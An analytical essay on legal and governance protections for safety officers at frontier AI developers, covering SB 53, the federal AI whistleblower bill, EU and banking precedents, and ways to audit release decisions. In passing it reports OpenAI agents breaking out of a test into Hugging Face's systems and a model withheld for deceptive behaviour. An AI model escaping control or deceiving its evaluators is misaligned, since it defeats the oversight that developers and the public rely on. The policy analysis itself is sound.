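Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, protects employees who report violations "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". SB 53's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, has no such phrase. A company could argue that legislators left it out on purpose, to exclude reports made as part of the job. That argument looks weak, because the section mainly protects people whose job is to deal with these risks, and the exclusion would leave almost none of them protected. No court seems to have decided the question, and a one-line amendment would settle it.

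So the exception poses a modest risk to an officer in California and a larger one in states whose laws don't address it. An officer can reduce the risk by stating in writing that a warning is a report of a danger or a violation, which makes it hard for the company to claim it took the warning for routine paperwork.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives different rights to two groups of employees. Any employee can report a violation of the law, including SB 53, under section 1102.5. "Covered employees" can also report certain dangers that don't involve a violation of the law. According to FindLaw, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

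A safety officer plainly belongs to the second group, but it is unclear how many colleagues do. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a think tank on AI law, explains that the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. The law mostly excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that a good lawyer might get some of them covered. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed the range of people the law protects.

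The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must come from a "catastrophic risk". The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

1. give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
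2. carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
3. escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out a lot. LawAI points out that the definition does not cover a cyberattack that a person directs, however large it is. An officer who believes that criminals will use a new model to shut down hospital computers would therefore need to find a violation of the law to report. A large developer violates SB 53 if it departs from its own safety framework. A vague framework gives staff much less to report than one that requires, for example, a cyberattack test before release, because skipping that test would be a violation.

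The Act protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The safety officer will usually be such a colleague, so an engineer who takes a concern to the officer is protected. An officer who warns the chief executive has reported to a superior. The Act doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, even if the danger is imminent. LawAI doubts whether members of Congress count as a federal authority.

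Large developers must also provide a channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

LawAI found that an employee can use this channel in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An engineer who honestly misreads a test log could therefore use the channel properly, lose anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company punishes them. The Act doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify the reporter. An officer can hardly stay anonymous anyway, because few other people have seen the same files.

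### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, even if it wasn't the main reason. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. Suppose an officer reports a skipped test in March and the company dismisses them in April for poor management. The timing would help the officer show that the report contributed. The company would have a strong defense if it had recorded the management problems in January, but a weak one if it first complained about them the week after the report.

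The employee can also ask for a court order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether the dismissal will frighten colleagues into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. This protection could matter more to a safety officer than damages, because damages paid in three years' time won't ensure that someone with the officer's knowledge is involved in the next launch. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which LawAI calls meagre for large developers.

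These disputes are difficult for outsiders to judge, and the timing of a dismissal can't settle them alone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

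A case is also harder to win if the officer only refused to sign and never reported anything. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law. It doesn't protect an officer who refuses to approve a model that is legal to release but that the officer considers too risky.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill's text lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the bill.

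The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues explain that this is a lower bar than the catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires. They give the example of an employee who warns the government that a model will break out of its test and into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. The bill would also bar companies from requiring staff to agree in advance to settle whistleblower disputes in private arbitration.

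The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and gives them six years to file a claim. The bill offers no financial reward. Sayidali and colleagues instead attribute the inclusion of contractors to a nearly identical amendment, which Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed in June 2026 for the annual defence bill.

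Neither version had become law by early November 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and it was still pending on November 5. The defence bill was also stuck. A July vote to begin Senate debate on it failed 50 to 46, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors may have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Half of the original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control need not hurt the bill.

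### European whistleblower law

The European Union has had a general whistleblower directive since 2019, and the AI Act extends it to violations of the Act from August 2, 2026. The directive protects people who report information they acquired in a work-related context, if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. This should include what a safety officer learns on the job.

The directive covers more people than SB 53. Contractors, job applicants, shareholders and board members can qualify, as can colleagues or relatives whom the employer might punish instead. LawAI considers SB 53's omission of relatives important because spouses in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. If an employer treats someone badly after they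 report, it must prove that it did so for reasons other than the report.

The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities fail to act on a report or when the public faces an imminent danger. However, it covers only breaches of EU law, so a danger that breaks no rule is outside it unless the conduct defeats the purpose of a rule, which can be disputed. The Code of Practice partly fills the gap, because companies that sign it promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks from their models.

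### Anthropic's reporting channels

Anthropic's staff can raise concerns informally or formally. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a forum for suggesting safety improvements, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The formal channel has the most detailed rules. Under version 3.4 of the policy, staff can report anonymously or by name and can choose who receives the report. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that turned out to be wrong. If the company confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it tells the board promptly and may tell the public.

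When a complaint concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. This rule is sensible, but that member could be Anthropic's chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO and could therefore receive a complaint about a report they both approved. The rule should require an independent director and also cover complaints about the chief executive.

Anthropic has published a separate policy on retaliation and on reports of suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed it and stressed that it covers only those suspected breaches. Other legal violations and misconduct come under policies that Anthropic had not published. AIWI thought research partners and outside evaluators could probably use the reporting channel too, which would make it wider than SB 53 in that respect.

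These measures protect people who bring reports to the RSO better than they protect the RSO. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against an engineer who files a report. The promise also covers an RSO who reports a violation, but not one who declines to approve a Risk Report, because that is a use of the RSO's powers rather than a report of a violation. The policy has no rule on who may remove the RSO or for what reasons. Anthropic's RSOs so far have been co-founders, who presumably need such a rule less than an outside hire would.

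Other developers have published less, or published later. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and its Preparedness Framework directs staff who suspect a violation to that policy. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. xAI's framework of August 2025 includes a sentence saying that employees can report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. These policies all cover people who report concerns, so a model for protecting the officer's post itself has to come from other industries.

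### Data protection officers

Article 38 of the EU's GDPR is one of the best-tested models for protecting an officer from retaliation. Under it, an employer may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for performing the officer's tasks. The officer takes no instructions on how to do those tasks and reports directly to the highest level of management. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

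An employer who wants to remove an officer can usually get around Article 38 by finding another reason. German law is stricter. A company that has to appoint a data protection officer can dismiss that person only for a cause serious enough to justify dismissal without notice, even if the reason has nothing to do with data protection. This protection continues for a year after the officer leaves the post.

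The German rule came before the EU's Court of Justice in *Leistritz* (2022). In January 2018, the engineering company Leistritz hired a woman to lead its legal team, and in February it made her its data protection officer as well. In July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both kinds of work. That would normally be a valid reason for dismissal in Germany, but the special rule requires a more serious one. Leistritz argued that German law could not be stricter than the GDPR.

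The court disagreed and held that a country may require just cause to dismiss a data protection officer, so long as the rule doesn't defeat the GDPR's aims. A rule would defeat them if it forced a company to keep an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or who failed to do the job. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled the dismissal void.

In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), by contrast, the officer lost. He was the data protection officer at a chip manufacturer and also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents staff. In December 2017 the company removed him as officer because the two roles conflicted. He kept his job, so the dispute was only about the post. The court again accepted the German requirement of just cause, and added that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the company processes personal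 data. The Federal Labour Court ruled in June 2023 that the two roles were generally incompatible and that X-FAB could remove him.

A safety officer who also leads research has a conflict of interest under the court's test in X-FAB, because that person helps decide which models to build. The conflict also gives the company a lawful ground to remove the officer whenever it chooses. X-FAB's officer had held two roles for more than two years before the company acted. An officer with only one job is more independent and harder to remove on a pretext.

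The German rule would be simple to write into an American contract but harder to enforce, because American courts usually award money for a broken employment contract and rarely order the employer to keep the person on. A statute could allow reinstatement. Until one exists, the best substitute is to require someone other than the chief executive to agree to the officer's removal.

### Board consent at banks

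Banking rules restrict the dismissal of senior risk officers. The EU's 2013 capital requirements directive forbids a bank to remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the board in its supervisory role. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, recommended in 2015 that the board or its risk committee approve any dismissal of a chief risk officer, and that the bank disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

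Paul Moore's case at the British bank HBOS is a well-known example of what such rules are meant to prevent. Moore, the head of regulatory risk, lost his job in 2004. In 2009 he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board the bank was growing too fast, and that the chief executive had then dismissed him and replaced him with a manager from sales. The bank replied that the accountants KPMG had investigated and found no link between his warnings and his departure. Moore had brought a whistleblowing claim, which ended in a settlement. HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, but that doesn't prove he was dismissed for his warnings.

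Board consent might not have saved Moore if the directors shared the chief executive's view of growth. Requiring it mainly makes directors hear both sides before the officer leaves and answer for the result. The Basel Committee's additions matter because directors will look harder at a removal they have to explain to a supervisor, but most AI developers have no supervisor. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee could give or refuse consent. At Anthropic, this could fall to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are more independent of the chief executive than the board is.

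A consent rule also has to define removal broadly. Without dismissing the officer, a chief executive can cut their pay, move the post three levels down or give its work to another team. OpenAI's reorganisation in 2026 left people arguing about whether its preparedness team still existed, and a consent rule that applied only to dismissals would not have resolved that dispute. The rule should also cover abolishing the post, changing its reporting line and reducing its powers. It should be in the company's bylaws or in an agreement with a regulator, because the chief executive may be able to change an ordinary internal policy.

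### Pay, unvested shares and silence

Much of an AI officer's pay may be in shares that vest, which means the officer earns them gradually by staying. Suppose an officer receives shares worth $8 million that vest evenly over four years. After 18 months, the officer has earned $3 million and would lose the other $5 million if dismissed. If the officer thinks blocking a release carries a one in five chance of dismissal, the expected cost of blocking it is $1 million in shares alone.

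In the earlier model of liability, an officer blocks a release when the chance of harm exceeds k/L, where k is the officer's loss from blocking and L is the loss if the released model causes harm. With k at $1 million and L at $5 million, the officer lets through any model with less than a 20% chance of causing harm. A company can remove the part of k that comes from losing unvested shares by letting them continue to vest when it removes the officer without just cause. Paying a larger share of the officer's compensation in cash would also help.

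Even vested shares may be at risk. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. According to Sayidali and colleagues, his refusal put nearly $2 million of his vested equity in doubt. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

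SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects, but not contracts that keep a former safety officer from warning the public. Anthropic promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company, and to leave staff free to disclose the existence of any non-disparagement clause. The company can amend that policy, so an officer would be safer with the same words in the employment contract.

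### Whether protection works

Formal protection may not stop employers from retaliating. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who had exposed a fraud and whose names were public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost important responsibilities. The figure relies on the employees' own accounts, and those who suffered retaliation may have been more likely to become publicly known. It still suggests that an officer who exposes wrongdoing should expect retaliation.

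Employees who seek legal remedies for retaliation have often lost. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) found that in the first three years of whistleblower claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, employees won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to administrative judges. Some of the claims were surely weak, but the investigators and judges also read the law narrowly. SB 53's rules on evidence resemble those of Sarbanes-Oxley, so they don't guarantee that employees will win.

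Money seems to have a clearer effect on whether people report. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, studied changes in unemployment benefits across American states. When benefits became more generous, workers made more complaints to the government about unsafe workplaces. The researchers attribute the increase to the lower cost of losing a job. Unemployment benefits are tiny compared with an AI researcher's pay, but the finding supports guaranteeing an officer's salary and shares.

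Making protection easier to get can also increase false reports. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), in which participants played managers, employees and prosecutors. When protection depended only on what employees claimed to believe, they made more true and more fraudulent reports, because reporting shielded low-performing employees from dismissal. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, and misconduct was harder to deter. Requiring some factual evidence reduced the problem. A safety officer's report can meet that standard fairly easily if it has to cite a test result or a missing record.

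There is less evidence on protecting an officer's post than on protecting the reports an officer makes. Central banks are a possible comparison, because their governors must sometimes resist the politicians who appointed them. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). In industrial countries, stronger legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries it didn't, and inflation was more closely related to how often governors lost their jobs. High inflation may itself get governors dismissed, so it's unclear which causes which. Still, the study gives reason to be cautious about relying on a removal rule before it has been tested.

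### Removing a poor officer

The main objection to dismissal protection is that it keeps bad officers in the job. An officer might be lazy, misunderstand the tests, or object to every release because objecting is the safest choice for their own position. A company stuck with such an officer will start to bypass them, and then it has no effective safety officer.

Allowing the company to remove the officer for cause solves most of this problem. The German rule didn't stop X-FAB from replacing its officer, and the Court of Justice would not accept a rule that protected an incompetent officer. The company should list the causes when it creates the post. They could include dishonesty, neglect of a written duty, a conflict of interest that the officer refuses to end, and a long record of poor predictions. Disagreeing with the chief executive about a release should not be on the list.

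Incompetence is the hardest of these grounds to prove, so some bad officers will keep their jobs. Suppose chief executives ask to remove 20 officers, 8 because they are bad at the job and 12 good ones because they are inconvenient. If the board committees approve 6 of the first group and 3 of the second, protection keeps 9 good officers and 2 bad ones in their jobs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often chief executives act from each motive, and nobody has counted. Protection carries little risk when the officer only advises, because a bad adviser does limited harm. A bad officer who can block releases can do much more, so the company should pair strong protection with a quick way to override individual objections.

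A single fixed term of four or five years limits how long the company has to keep a mediocre officer, and the officer doesn't have to please anyone to win a second term. A renewable one-year term would let the chief executive remove the officer at the end of any year by not renewing it.

The procedure needs a deadline, because a dispute that drags on for months leaves nobody in charge. The chief executive would give the committee written reasons, the officer would reply, and the committee would decide within, say, 30 days. In urgent cases, such as suspected theft of a model, the committee's chair could suspend the officer on full pay and let the deputy take over. Any objection the officer had already filed should stand until the committee rules on it, so that a chief executive can't get a model released over that objection by starting to remove the officer.

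## Recognising when the post distorts decisions

A company can protect its safety officer from dismissal and still make worse decisions than it would without a safety officer. A post that distorts decisions often looks from outside much like one that works, so a board has to know the warning signs.

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The post exists for show | Nobody can name a release that changed because of the officer |
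| The officer takes the blame for others' decisions | The officer's name is on the incident report but not on the decision |
| Colleagues stop attending to risk | The officer keeps finding problems that a model's own developers could easily have seen |
| The officer sides with management | When the officer and outside testers disagree, the officer is nearly always more reassuring |
| Every decision waits on one person | Files sit unread for days before the officer opens them |

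### A post that exists for show

Vague laws give companies a reason to create compliance offices. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers to work out what compliance involved. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace when they set up equal opportunity offices and rules against discrimination. She argued that these were, at least initially, visible symbols of compliance, which an employer could create while changing little about whom it hired or promoted.

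*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed about a thousand federal court opinions in discrimination cases and found that judges increasingly treated such offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. The same could happen under AI law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their governance practices, and a developer can easily describe a safety officer's post whether or not it is effective.

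Some offices do change things, as the diversity study discussed earlier found for full-time staff and committees. A board therefore has to look at what the officer does. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* found that safety staff had been present during the mission's management discussions but passive, so checking only whether they attended would have missed the problem.

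A better check is to ask the officer for three releases that changed because of their work, such as an added test or a postponed launch, and then ask the product teams whether they remember the changes the same way. An officer who can't name one after a year may have reviewed only safe models, but should still be able to show the questions they asked and the answers they got.

### An officer who takes the blame

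Unions in South Korea suspected companies of hiring safety officers to shield their chief executives. A board can test for this after something goes wrong by comparing the people who made the decision or could have changed it with the people the company disciplined or publicly blamed.

Suppose the chief executive cuts a test from three weeks to one and the officer objects in writing. The model later causes harm, and the company announces that its safety department failed to find the problem. The officer is then blamed without being at fault. An officer who had the full three weeks and never read the results would share responsibility for the harm as well as being blamed for it.

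The dates also help show whether the company wanted the officer's opinion. If the sales team promised a model to customers on March 1 and the officer received the file on March 10, the company probably wanted only a signature.

### Colleagues who stop looking

Suppose researchers notice 60% of the serious problems in their own models, and a new safety officer notices half of those they miss. The company then misses 20% of the problems, down from 40%. But suppose the researchers relax because someone else is now checking, and notice only 20%. The officer catches half of the remaining 80%, so the company misses 40% again. If the researchers relax any further, the company misses more problems than it did without the officer.

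In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argued that extra guards at nuclear sites can reduce security if each group relies on the others. He described how this can happen but did not measure how often it does. In 2013, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards blamed the three lines for giving banks a false sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people making the money.

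If engineers raise fewer concerns, they may have stopped looking for problems, or the models may have improved. A record of who found each problem and who could have found it sooner helps to tell which. If the officer's team keeps finding faults that appear on the first page of the developers' own test logs, the developers have probably stopped reading the logs.

### An officer who sides with management

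Even an honest officer can come to see problems as management does. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside companies. They wanted to restore smooth working relations and tended to treat discrimination claims as ordinary management problems, such as personality clashes. A safety officer might similarly come to see a worrying test result mainly as a threat to the launch date.

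A board can check whether the post is distorting the officer's judgments by comparing them with those of outside testers. Suppose they disagree about ten models, and the officer is more reassuring about nine of them. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the officer would be more reassuring about at least nine only about 1% of the time. But the testers could be biased, or might not know about safeguards the officer has seen, so the board should also check whose predictions came true.

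### Paul Moore and the risk function at HBOS

The fullest public record of a failed risk function comes from HBOS, the bank where Paul Moore lost his job as head of regulatory risk. The financial regulator said in 2009 that its own inquiries and KPMG's had found the bank's changes to its risk function appropriate. But KPMG also audited HBOS's accounts, so it was reviewing an important client.

Later inquiries were much harsher about the bank. In *An accident waiting to happen* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the risk function a cardinal weakness. Successive group risk directors had little experience of running a risk function, and the lending divisions held the real power. The directors also knew that their hopes of promotion lay in other parts of the bank, so they had a reason not to make enemies there. The regulators' report, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015),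 held the board and senior management ultimately responsible and found that they had treated risk management as a constraint on the business.

These findings support Moore's general complaint, though they don't settle why he lost his job. Giving him more power probably wouldn't have saved the bank, because his warnings were largely about the pressure to sell in its retail business. Its worst losses came from corporate lending, where about £25 billion of loans went bad between 2008 and 2011.

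HBOS kept its senior risk posts filled throughout, so checking whether someone held the title would not have revealed a problem. The officers' careers were a better warning sign. When a sales manager replaces a risk specialist, a board should ask what the new officer knows about risk and where they hope to work next.

### Decisions that wait on one person

A conscientious officer can also do harm by being too busy. Suppose release files arrive at random, and the officer needs two days for each on average, with wide variation. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the officer opens a file:

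wait = 2 days × u/(1 − u)

Here u is the share of the officer's time already taken. The wait is 2 days when u is 50%, 8 days when it is 80% and 18 days when it is 90%. If an officer is busy 80% of the time, an eighth more files will more than double the wait.

Product teams will respond by calling launches minor updates or pressing for a quick answer. Giving the officer a deadline may only replace the delay with a rushed review. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved by US regulators just before a review deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Agency staff disputed the data, so the finding is suggestive at best.

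The company should record how long a file waits separately from how long the officer works on it. If a file takes ten days because it sat unopened for eight, the officer needs a deputy, but an officer who spent the ten days on further tests may be doing what the company hired them to do.

### Turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders

When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left after Leike and Ilya Sutskever, including the co-founder John Schulman. The people in charge of safety have kept changing since then.

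| Area | Leader | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Left in May 2024 |
| Alignment, after Leike | John Schulman | Left in August 2024 |
| Preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Moved to other work in July 2024 |
| Preparedness | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Had stepped down by April 2025 |
| Preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro | Joined in February 2026, no longer in the post by August |
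| Safety systems | Lilian Weng | Left in November 2024 |
| Safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Announced his departure in July 2026 |

The preparedness job is the most worrying case. Three people have held it since late 2023, each for less than a year, and it was vacant for about ten months before Scandinaro joined. A leader who stays for nine months sees only a few major launches and has little chance to learn which of their predictions were wrong.

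Turnover alone can't show that the company ignored these people. Safety researchers are in great demand, and Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic. Anthropic loses safety leaders too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he gave no specific reason for leaving. A board would learn more if an independent director privately interviewed each departing leader about what they had objected to and what happened next.

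### David Robinson's resignation

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI. News reports describe him variously as a "safety employee" and the company's "safety lead". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying he "led the writing of the safety reports" that OpenAI published with each major launch. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he spent three and a half years at the company, oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework.

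Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, which become unacceptable as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He wrote that they should also draw on safety experts from such fields and wait for better science before building much more capable models.

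He blamed the company's culture as well as its rules. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* adds that he thought stronger safety incentives would have to come from outside the companies, and that he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

Robinson's judgment deserves weight because few critics have followed so many launches from inside. But he led the writing of safety reports and did not approve launches, so his resignation is poor evidence on whether an officer with the power to block a launch would have done better. It is more relevant to the danger of a post that exists for show, since a company can publish a detailed safety report with every major model while the person in charge of those reports believes it is taking too little care.

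### Who answered for the incidents of 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the company's most severe incident so far. Asianet Newsable reports his comment and OpenAI's pause in some of the training of its latest models, but does not identify who ordered the pause. OpenAI's statement after Robinson's essay used the first person plural: "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

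Naming one responsible officer would have been awkward during that summer's departures and reorganisation. Saachi Jain later explained publicly why OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Voice of Sikkim, she said the model had done badly on alignment tests and had been more deceptive. An officer who explains a decision may have made it, recommended it or only heard about it afterwards.

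Anthropic also had incidents in tests that summer. In August it announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Since its RSO approves relevant development decisions, he could well have ordered or approved the pause, but outsiders can't tell from the policy whether he did.

Anthropic has had an RSO since 2023 and OpenAI relies more on a committee, but both companies had incidents and paused work, so the incidents and pauses don't show by themselves whether a named officer helped. An officer may have prevented something worse, or both companies may have paused because executives feared customers and regulators. To find out, an investigator would need to know who first asked for each pause, when they asked, and how long the company then took to pause.

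### Internal audit

An internal auditor could collect that information. Internal audit, the third of the three lines, is a team independent of senior management that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes this from the looser use of the phrase for any check a company does on itself, such as a developer testing its own models.

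Schuett argues that an internal audit team could find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary companies. Well-run companies are also more likely to pay for good auditors, so the audits may not be the cause of the better results.

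He also describes three limits of audits. They slow people down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. The last limit is a serious problem when auditors judge the quality of a model test. It matters less when they check the safety officer, because they need no expertise in AI to see that the company launched without answering an objection it had received the day before.

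*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of governance, which includes release approvals and overrides. Model audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest as people find new ways around safeguards. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to be cheaper and to stay valid longer because governance structures rarely change. That assumption of stability looks optimistic for a company like OpenAI, which rearranged its safety teams more than once in 2026. An auditor there should repeat the governance audit after each reorganisation.

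It is hard to decide how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would typically review three past releases. They discuss quarterly audits, quick reviews after particular events and continuous checks, all of which interrupt the safety staff more often. A company could set the software that records release decisions to alert the auditor to every override, and hold the longer interviews once a year.

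The company must also choose between its own auditors and outsiders. Its own staff can see more secrets but depend on it for their careers, while an outside firm may be more independent but creates another route for leaks. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and controls what each may see. For this to work, the board's audit committee has to appoint that executive and set their pay, or the auditor could need the same protection as the safety officer.

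### Outside reviews

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only once the company's models cross the threshold for automating AI research. Version 3.1 of the policy set that threshold very high. Anthropic would treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI had plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. The RSO could therefore approve many reports before an outside review was required.

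Anthropic also publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress towards them. Outsiders can at least see which goals the company has dropped or missed.

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are closer to a check on the post, because they cover the designation and empowerment of senior personnel. An auditor could check designation by reading the framework. To check empowerment, the auditor would need to know which files the officer asked for and didn't get, how often a superior overrode the officer, and whether the officer's budget matched the request. An auditor who skips those questions could easily certify the kind of symbolic office that Edelman described.

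### Reading a log of 40 release decisions

Suppose an auditor obtains a log of decisions on 40 proposed releases. The officer objected to 6 of them (15%), and the chief executive overrode 5 of those objections, so the officer stopped one release (2.5%). The auditor then looks up which of the released models had a serious safety problem within a year.

| Decision | Number | Serious problem within a year |
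|---|---|---|
| No objection, released | 34 | 3 |
| Objection overridden, released | 5 | 2 |
| Objection upheld, not released | 1 | Unknown |

Five overrides in six objections (83%) is only weak evidence that objecting rarely changes the result. If the chief executive decided each objection by tossing a coin, five or more of the six would be overridden about 11% of the time.

Problems followed 40% of the overridden objections and only 9% of the unopposed releases, which suggests that the officer noticed something real. This could also be luck. If the officer had picked five of the 39 released models at random, there would have been about an 11% chance of picking at least two of the five problem models. Nobody can know whether the upheld objection prevented any harm, because that model was never released.

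The log can't show whether the chief executive was wrong to override, either. Three of the five overridden releases caused no known trouble, and the benefits of the other two may have outweighed the harm. The written reasons are more informative than the number of overrides. They can show whether the chief executive took the officer seriously, for example by limiting each disputed release to a few customers, or just cited a competitor's upcoming launch all five times.

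Some of the officer's influence won't appear as an objection. If the officer asked for more tests on nine other models, and the developers fixed the problems those tests found, the officer improved nine releases that the log records as unopposed. The log should therefore also include the officer's requests for evidence and the changes developers made before the decision.

A log with no objections is even harder to interpret. The officer may be frightened, captured or too busy to read the files, or may be so effective that developers fix every problem in advance. It's also possible that every model was safe enough. If one release in 20 deserves an objection, a perfect officer has about a 13% chance of finding nothing to object to in 40 releases. That chance rises to about 67% if only one release in 100 deserves an objection.

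If the officer's log records no objections, the auditor can compare it with other records. Unresolved test failures and worried messages from engineers would make the lack of objections suspicious. The board could also run a drill in which the officer receives a realistic file for an invented model with an important test missing. If the officer approves it, the board can then ask whether they didn't read the file or were afraid to object.

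### Other measures

The same records can supply several other measures, each of which can mislead on its own.

| Measure | Warning sign | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed for review, from complete file to decision | The typical period falls from eight working days to three | More of the releases are small updates |
| Officer tenure, including months when the post is empty | Officers leave soon after they object | Other companies offered them better jobs |
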